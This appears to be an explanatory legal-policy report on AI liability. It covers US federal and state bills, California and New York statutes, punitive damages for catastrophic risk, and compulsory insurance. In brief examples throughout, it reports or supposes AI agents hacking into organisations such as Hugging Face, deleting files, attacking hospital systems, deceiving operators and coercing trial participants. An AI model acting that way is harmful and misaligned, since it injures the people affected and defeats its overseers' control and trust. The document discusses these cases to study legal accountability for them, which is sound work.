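The category would also produce odd results in the two examples. The hiring system would fall under strict liability, but the wellness chatbot probably would not, although it put someone in hospital. Strict liability is also harder to apply to hiring. A pedestrian's injury from a driverless car is plainly a harm, but a rejected job application may not be, because a hiring system is supposed to turn most applicants down. A court would still need a test for which rejections were wrongful, which would bring back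 much of the argument about fault and defects that Bertolini wants to avoid.

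## American bills and statutes on AI liability

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on liability for AI. Members have proposed measures ranging from strict liability for developers to immunity from lawsuits, but bills not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Some states have passed their own laws. California lets people sue over certain failures of companion chatbots and bars companies from blaming the AI as a defense. The California and New York statutes on the most advanced models rely instead on penalties paid to the state.

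### Bills that would make it easier to sue

| Measure | Main rule | Who could sue | Remedy | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | AI systems are products, and developers are liable for defects | Individuals, classes of individuals, US and state attorneys general | Damages, injunctions and legal costs; civil penalties in cases the US attorney general brings | Senate committee, June 2026 |
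| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbots are open to product liability claims | Injured people | Damages | Assembly Appropriations Committee, October 2026 |
| Illinois HB5044 | A provider is liable for injuring a user, however careful it was | Injured users | Damages | House Rules Committee, March 2026 |
| New York S5668 | A chatbot's owner is liable for false or harmful answers | Users who suffer a loss | Damages | Senate committee, January 2026 |
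| AI Agent Accountability Act (federal) | Hacking law covers makers and operators of AI agents | Prosecutors and probably victims | Criminal penalties and damages | Announced in October 2026 |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | Companies answer for chatbots that take part in crimes | Probably the state | Fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor | Proposal |

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would settle whether AI is a product or a service by treating it as a product. A claimant could win by proving careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, with strict liability applying only to the last.

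Someone who challenged a design would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of the design, so a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that it never intended an ability. The requirement to show an alternative design refers to the claim for careless design, but the bill leaves unclear whether it also applies to strict liability, an important question that courts would have to decide.

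The bill covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, so unlike Europe's new product liability rules, it could help someone who lost savings by following a chatbot's advice. The bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes only individuals and attorneys general. A company whose servers were damaged by an AI agent apparently could not sue under it.

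If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can then try to recover the money. That would protect people injured by a chatbot whose developer had gone bankrupt, as long as a different company had deployed it. It would also expose small businesses to liability for systems they cannot inspect. The definition of a deployer includes people who use AI for personal purposes, so in theory a private individual could be liable in place of an insolvent developer.

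The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says developers use such terms to shift liability onto smaller firms that can barely test the underlying model. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, if the claimant sued within four years of discovering the harm and its cause.

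Supporters present the AI LEAD Act as ordinary law. In a statement released by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Transparency Coalition pointed out that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that Congress would be basing a federal system on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. *Garcia*, the best-known of those suits, settled without such a finding. The bill states that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but that statement cannot settle a First Amendment question. In June 2026 the bill was still in the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

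### Strict liability for chatbots in the states

New Jersey's bill has moved further than most. A state Assembly committee approved it on October 19, two weeks after its introduction, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the privacy group EPIC. Supporters say they based it on a model bill that EPIC wrote with two consumer organisations. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would also stop companies from using people's chats to target advertisements.

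The strictest text is probably the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), HB5044. A provider would have a duty to ensure that its chatbot did not injure a user, and would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The official summary does not mention a requirement to prove a defect. On a literal reading, a provider could be liable when a user falls off a ladder while following correct instructions for cleaning a gutter. Courts might avoid that result by requiring proof of a defect, since the bill also says that chatbots should be treated like other products.

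NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators that the main error in HB5044 was to treat AI systems as products. It argued that the state's fraud and negligence laws already punish bad actors without punishing responsible developers. Negligence law works less well than this suggests when the company holds the evidence of its own carelessness. But the bill would do nothing for people who are not users, such as Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT.

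New York's S5668 would impose liability for a chatbot's misleading or incorrect information if a user suffered "financial loss or other demonstrable harm", according to BillTrack50's *NY S05668*. It would therefore cover someone like Jake Moffatt, who lost money because Air Canada's chatbot gave him incorrect information about a fare.

### Bills prompted by AI agents and crime

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. In early reports, Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had formally introduced the bill, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it.

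The bill would amend the federal hacking law, which currently requires intentional access. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

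"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and serious crimes usually require more than negligence. There are precedents, such as the Clean Water Act, which makes some negligent pollution a crime. The leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could rarely deny knowing about it, and most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges over these hacks by AI agents under the present law. Bailey also doubts that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that after several incidents, companies can no longer say they did not know what their agents might do. If courts agreed, prosecutors would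 have less need for a new statute.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The news site Forkast reports that companies would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to fix known loopholes. Unlike most civil penalties, the proposal would send some money to victims.

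### California's rules for claimants

Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI acted on its own. The statute creates no new claim. As the website Humanoid Liability explains, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, that the claimant was partly at fault or that they took ordinary care.

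AB 316 therefore matters less than it may seem. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files cannot argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, often using the same evidence.

SB 243, which took effect the same day, does create a right to sue. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to take extra precautions with minors. Someone injured by a violation can seek an injunction and the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Humanoid Liability calls it the first state AI law to let victims sue directly.

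### Penalties that go to the state

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the largest developers of advanced models. Both require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

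These penalties go to the state, so they do not compensate victims. Even if California divided a $1 million penalty among 60 injured people, each would get less than $17,000. The duties are also only loosely connected to injury. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, a developer that had followed its published plan and reported the incident on time might owe no penalty. A company could also owe a penalty for reporting an incident late even if nobody was injured.

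Victims can still sue under ordinary law, and the disclosures may help them. If a company skipped a test that its plan promised, a claimant has evidence of carelessness that she might otherwise never have found.

Several federal proposals take the same approach:

- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would turn state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones, with civil penalties and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).
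- The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.
- Hawley's GUARD Act, which in its original form would ban AI companions for minors, reached the Senate's calendar in May, as the text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) records.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed one in June 2025 in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which has not become law. The bill would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use it to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and tell professionals about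 its known limits and failures. The protection would not cover recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud.

The argument for this is that professionals are trained to check their tools and already carry insurance. Suppose a start-up sells a note-taking tool to 2,000 doctors for $600 a year each. One $1 million judgment would take most of its $1.2 million in revenue, whereas malpractice insurers already spread such losses among thousands of doctors. Disclosure would also help doctors choose between products.

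But a doctor cannot retrain the model, and the developer usually knows more about how often it fails. Once a developer had disclosed an error rate, liability would give it no reason to reduce that rate. It might still do so to win customers, since doctors who are liable for errors have good reason to buy the more accurate product. That incentive is weakest when a hospital chooses the software and the doctors have to use it.

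In spring 2026, Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, a broader liability shield that OpenAI supported. The bill would protect developers of advanced models from liability for certain "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under this threshold, if an agent attacked hospital computers on its own and seriously injured 90 patients, they could sue for negligence, but if it seriously injured 110, they might not be able to.

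Supporters of the liability shield can argue that no company could pay for a catastrophe anyway, so the threat of liability mainly deters investment. But society most wants companies to prevent the largest harms, and the shield would remove the incentive to do more than publish reports and avoid recklessness.

### Overriding state law

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law on the same subject. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could give people stronger protection. Other proposals would pre-empt more state law. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has drafted a statute to set one national rule for how developers design, train, evaluate and release models. He argues that differing state rules slow innovation and especially burden start-ups and open-source projects.

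Ball's case is strongest for rules on training and testing, because a company cannot sensibly train a different model for each state. It is weaker for liability, since carmakers have long sold the same cars under 50 states' product liability laws. His draft would keep general state law, including the judge-made law of negligence. That would protect victims but make the national rule less uniform, because juries in different states could still disagree about whether a model's design was careless.

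The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a federal duty to prevent foreseeable harm and override some state AI rules. Its stated aim is a single rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the bill's exceptions may leave considerable room for state consumer protection law.

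In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Such a rule would block much of what Florida's attorney general proposes. Many Republicans fear that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and several said so at a hearing described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

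The main objection to federal pre-emption is that the United States has no general federal law of negligence. If Congress overrode state claims without creating federal ones, people injured by AI could lose their only route to compensation. The Senate showed little support for that kind of pre-emption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws.

### One injury under three bills

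Suppose a clinic asks patients to tell a chatbot which medicines they take. One patient lists her blood thinner, but the chatbot leaves it out of the summary it gives her doctor. The doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens the blood thinner's effect, and the patient bleeds internally. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to $80,000. The developer had tested the chatbot carefully and told doctors that it omits about one medicine in 200.

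| | Illinois HB5044 | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must prove against the developer | The chatbot caused her injury | Usually, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | Recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud |
| Does careful testing protect the developer? | No | Against a negligence claim, but not strict liability | Not needed if it made the required disclosures |
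| Likely result | The developer pays | She could win if a simple check against her own list would have caught the omission | The developer pays nothing |

Under the RISE Act, the patient would have to sue the doctor or the clinic. She would probably win if a careful doctor would have asked about her medicines again. But if a court thought it reasonable to rely on a summary that is right 99.5% of the time, nobody would have been negligent and she would bear the $80,000 herself.

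The bills would also give the developer different incentives to improve the chatbot. If 50 patients a year suffered the same injury, HB5044 would cost the developer about $4 million a year, so it would save money by adopting any fix that cost less. Under the RISE Act, the developer would pay for the fix only if clinics demanded one. HB5044 could also lead the developer to raise its prices or stop serving clinics, even if its chatbot missed fewer medicines than the nurses who previously took patients' histories.

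## Strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance as designs for AI

In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), the legal scholar Anat Lior argues that courts can handle AI with existing tort law. Other scholars want new rules. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would decide liability without asking what anyone intended, and Gabriel Weil would make companies pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. Weil and others would also require AI developers to buy insurance. Many American insurers are currently excluding AI from their policies.

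### Lior's case for ordinary tort law

Tort law has adapted to factories, cars and the internet, and Lior expects it to adapt to AI. Proving that a harm was foreseeable is difficult because AI systems often do things nobody predicted. Lior replies that courts can judge foreseeability in general terms. A developer may be unable to predict which lie an AI agent will tell, but experts have long warned that AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. She thinks those warnings should be enough to establish foreseeability.

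Lior also wants courts to use market share liability more often. In 1980 California's highest court let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, even though they could not tell which company had made the pills. Each company's liability depended on its share of the market. Lior would extend this to people who cannot identify the developer of the AI that harmed them. But courts have rarely applied the rule to anything except DES, partly because every company's pills were the same. AI models from different companies can behave very differently.

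Lior would also treat an AI system like an employee. Employers must pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause at work, however carefully they supervised them, but not for what employees do for their own purposes. She argues that an AI system has no purposes of its own, so whoever controls it should be liable for everything it does. That could help Hugging Face, which would not have to show that OpenAI itself had been careless. However, employers are liable only for an employee's wrongs, so a court would still need a standard for deciding whether software had behaved wrongfully.

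*Garcia* gives Lior some support, since it went ahead under ordinary tort law six months after her article appeared. The history she cites supports her less, because one of her examples is workers' compensation, a statutory system that replaced tort law for most workplace injuries. American legislatures created it because injured workers so often lost their negligence suits.

### Objective standards for software without intentions

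Many laws depend on what a defendant intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape these laws by using software, which has no intentions. They would have courts apply two methods already used for people. Courts could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They could also apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

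The people and companies behind the system would bear the liability. They could be liable for what it does on their behalf, for designing, training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to others when they should have known it was dangerous. A company could not lower its duties by replacing a person with software. If a human financial adviser must put clients first, a chatbot that replaces the adviser would have to meet the same standard.

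Ayres and Balkin argue that the law makes liability depend on a person's state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. A journalist who could be sued for any honest mistake about a politician might stop writing about politicians. Software does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. But the company that runs the software may well block lawful answers to avoid lawsuits.

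Under their approach, Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement, would not have had to prove actual malice. He would still have needed to show that OpenAI had designed or trained ChatGPT carelessly, and he offered no evidence of that. In a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions, not whether anyone intended the attack. The approach suits compensation better than criminal law, where it could send engineers to prison for carelessness.

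### Weil's punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could collect compensation for them. If an AI system killed a million people, no company or insurer could pay the damages, so a developer has little more to fear from them than from an ordinary bankruptcy. After a still larger disaster, there might be no working court to hear the claims.

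Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. He was still promoting the plan in February 2026, in a talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil would extend it to training and releasing unpredictable AI systems. He thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making. Similarly, a court might ask whether an AI developer skipped a standard test, but not whether the developer should have released the system at all. Weil doubts that courts will soon treat software as abnormally dangerous, though he thinks they could do so with little change to existing law.

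After a smaller accident, his punitive damages would charge a company for the catastrophe it had risked. Suppose a developer releases an agent with a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident, which the developer could pay for, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss. That loss equals about a million deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value US regulators use. The expected unpaid harm is a millionth of $10 trillion, or $10 million.

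A court can charge the developer for this $10 million only if the smaller accident happens. Because the chance of that is 1%, the award has to be 100 times larger, or $1 billion, on top of the $50 million in compensation. When the developer decides whether to release the agent, it then faces a 1% chance of paying the $1 billion, which averages out to the $10 million it would otherwise have ignored.

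Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to each claimant:

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this claimant | $1 billion |
| N | Expected harm that nobody could pay for | $10 million |
| CP | The claimant's own loss | $50 million |
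| CT | All the payable harm the company should have expected to cause | $500,000 (1% of $50 million) |
| EP ÷ EA | How closely this kind of accident is tied to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average payable accident | 1 |

The last ratio directs more of the money to accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident by deceiving its operators, and a 1% chance of causing another of the same size by misreading a medicine label. Precautions that halve the risk of deception also halve the risk of catastrophe, while precautions that halve the risk of misreading reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. Weil's formula would add about $833 million to the damages for the first accident and $167 million to those for the second, so the developer would have more reason to prevent deception.

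In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil's best-known example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. A court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, and awards each participant $20 million, or $2 billion in total. This calculation leaves out the chance that no such accident would have happened. If the accident had only a 1% chance, the company would have expected to pay just $20 million for creating a $2 billion expected loss. To deter it fully, the court would have to award $200 billion.

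### Can courts estimate the odds?

A jury would have to decide how high a reasonable person with the company's information would have estimated the risk to be before releasing the system. Weil suggests using safety tests. For each route to catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that the model is able to follow it, and then the chance that it would do so if it could. If each is one in 1,000, the combined chance is one in a million. Developers already test what their models can do, but it is much harder to estimate how likely a model is to do something in circumstances that have never arisen.

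Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the award. If the jury in the earlier example put the risk of catastrophe at one in 100,000, the award would be $10 billion, and at one in ten million it would be $100 million. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that juries need only be right on average, because a company responds to what it expects to pay.

Juries' overestimates make up for their underestimates only if the company can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $100 million or $1.9 billion, an average of $1 billion. A company worth $1 billion would pay either $100 million or everything it has, an average of $550 million.

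Weil's best reply is that regulators face the same uncertainty. Anyone deciding how strict a safety rule should be has to judge the size of the risk, and a jury can at least learn from how the system failed. But a regulator can require a sensible test without defending a particular probability, whereas the jury's estimate of the probability directly determines the award.

Cristian Trout, a researcher who favours insurance, doubts that such awards would make companies more careful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that they would send developers such a noisy signal that good lawyers might seem a safer investment than safety work. McMichael (2013) cites evidence that existing punitive damages do little to increase precautions. That evidence does not test Weil's formula, but his awards could be as hard to predict as existing ones.

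### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages for a $1 million injury. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The awards Weil proposes would often be that large. In the agent example, the ratio is 20 to one, and a limit of nine to one would reduce the award from $1 billion to $450 million. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to one, and the same limit would reduce the total from $2 billion to $90 million.

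There are precedents on both sides. In 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, and in Weil's cases they have not been injured yet.

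Courts also generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so a careless developer would not owe them. Weil thinks this makes little economic sense. He draws on the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued in the 1990s that damages should offset the chance that an injurer escapes liability. For example, if a company has to pay for only one in four of the injuries it causes, it should pay four times the harm for that one. Courts have not adopted their approach, and Weil does not expect them to adopt his either.

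A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, and a clear statute might ease the constitutional problem by warning companies of what they could owe. But Weil acknowledges that legislators who change tort law nearly always restrict liability. Many states have also capped punitive damages, as *Taming Blockbuster Punitive Damages* notes, though often with exceptions.

### Would the company survive the award?

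The rarer the smaller accidents, the larger each award must be. These figures all cover the same $10 million of expected unpaid harm:

| Chance of a payable accident | Punitive award needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion |
| 0.01% | $100 billion |

Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion to settle its copyright case, but Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. If a start-up worth $200 million had a 1% chance of facing the $1 billion award, it would stand to lose only $2 million on average, because it could not pay more than it was worth. Weil's remedy would then be weakened by developers' inability to pay, which is the problem he designed it to solve.

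The plan also depends on smaller accidents happening. Weil concedes that it would work badly if the most dangerous systems gave no warning. Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He replies that the threat of damages could work even if no court ever awarded them, as long as companies think such accidents are reasonably likely.

### Compulsory insurance

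Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance before they train or release powerful systems. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) proposes that the required cover rise with the system's dangerous abilities. In the example, an insurer would charge at least $10.5 million to cover a 1% chance of paying $1.05 billion. The start-up would have to pay that in advance, even if its founders did not believe the danger was real. Its premium might fall if it convinced the insurer that it had halved the chance of an accident without adding to the catastrophic risk in other ways.

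This would require another change in the law, because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. The $100 billion award would also far exceed the largest existing policies, which Weil put at about $10 billion in 2024.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss and charging riskier ones more. Critics have found that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win business, or reward customers for paperwork that does not make anyone safer.

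*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurance is most likely to improve safety when it covers catastrophic harm to people who are not the company's customers, because they cannot respond to harm by taking their business elsewhere. Trout recommends making insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

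### The nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes basing AI liability on the rules for nuclear power. These rules channel liability to the plant's operator, so victims do not have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. They also cap total liability and require insurance, which insurers provide by pooling their money. In the United States, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. If the damage exceeds that, reactor owners across the country must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

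Trout would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so victims would receive more than they would now if liability were capped well above a developer's assets and insurance covered the whole amount.

Pooling can also make insurers better inspectors, because they do not risk losing customers to a more lenient rival. American nuclear insurers send engineers to check plants. The nuclear industry's own safety body once gave a utility's board and the government regulator warnings that the utility's top executives had ignored, which led to the executives' dismissal.

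Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that governments know how to make reactors safe through regulation, but nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI systems, so developers should bear the risk of the largest losses. In his view, a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. His objection is strongest for losses above the cap, because Trout's plan would give developers no financial reason to prevent them.

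For those losses, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee each time they train a powerful model. Experts would estimate the chance of various disasters, and the government would reward them for answering honestly. In the earlier example, the developer would pay $10 million in advance instead of facing a 1% chance of a $1 billion award. The government would not have to wait for an accident or be bound by the constitutional limits on punitive damages, but it would have to estimate the risk before seeing how the system failed.

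Tran considers it an open question whether governments should use public money to cover the risks of private AI companies. She notes that AI, unlike vaccination or renewable energy, does not clearly generate public goods.

### What insurers were offering in 2025 and 2026

Lior noted in 2024 that Munich Re and Vouch offered AI cover, and Tran reported in January 2026 that major insurers were testing policies for losses from chatbots' false answers. But American insurers were also removing AI cover from the general liability policies that most businesses rely on.

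In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and that no state-licensed insurer offered replacement cover. By September, a standard exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found similar exclusions spreading through professional liability policies.

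Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that many businesses do not know they have lost cover. Her company sells risk data to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Some British insurers have instead begun to state expressly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

These exclusions matter most to people harmed by small deployers. If a clinic's chatbot injures a patient and the clinic's insurance policy excludes generative AI, she may win a judgment that the clinic cannot pay. She may also have to wait while the clinic and its insurer argue about whether AI caused the injury. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

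AI may still be insurable despite the exclusions. Insurers also excluded cyberattacks from many general policies, and businesses now buy separate cyber insurance. But if a legislature required cover that no insurer would sell, it would effectively ban any system whose developer could not afford to insure itself. Weil accepts that outcome. He thinks a developer should not release a system if neither an insurer nor its own investors will back it.

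### Which harms suit liability, and which suit regulation?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than the government does, because it lets them choose the precautions. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Liability usually costs less to administer, since courts get involved only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

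| Harm | Could the company pay? | Would victims sue? | Better main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice from a large developer's chatbot | Usually | Often, if the injury is serious | Liability |
| Biased hiring system | Usually | Rarely, because applicants do not know why they lost | Regulation, such as compulsory audits |
| Face database built from public photographs | Often not, if millions claim | Rarely alone, because each loss is small | Regulation |
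| AI-assisted biological attack | No | Perhaps, but for far more than the company has | Regulation and compulsory insurance |

The developer probably knows most about the risk in the first and last rows. For dangerous advice, the other considerations also favour liability if victims can prove their cases, and the EU's new presumptions about defects should help them. For a biological attack, Shavell's considerations conflict, because governments' limited knowledge of how to make AI safe, which Weil emphasises, favours liability, while the company's inability to pay favours regulation. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so supervising them would cost little compared with the possible losses.

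Arnold recommended a similar division to the US Senate in 2023. He wanted Congress to make developers look for dangers before release if the harm would be hard to contain or repair, and to adopt rules that encouraged them to find and fix problems quickly if they could contain the harm. He also recommended strict liability for attacks that use biological or chemical weapons, so he did not see regulation as a substitute for lawsuits.

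Weil would rely on liability wherever possible, but he accepts that it cannot deal with some harms. For example, an individual voter could not easily sue over election disinformation. If one company published a model that helped its rivals catch up, and this pushed another company into releasing something unsafe, a court would not hold the first company liable. For that reason, he thinks some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

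Shavell thought that society should often use both liability and regulation. If a government set a testing standard, for instance, liability would give developers that met it a reason to look for dangers the standard had missed.
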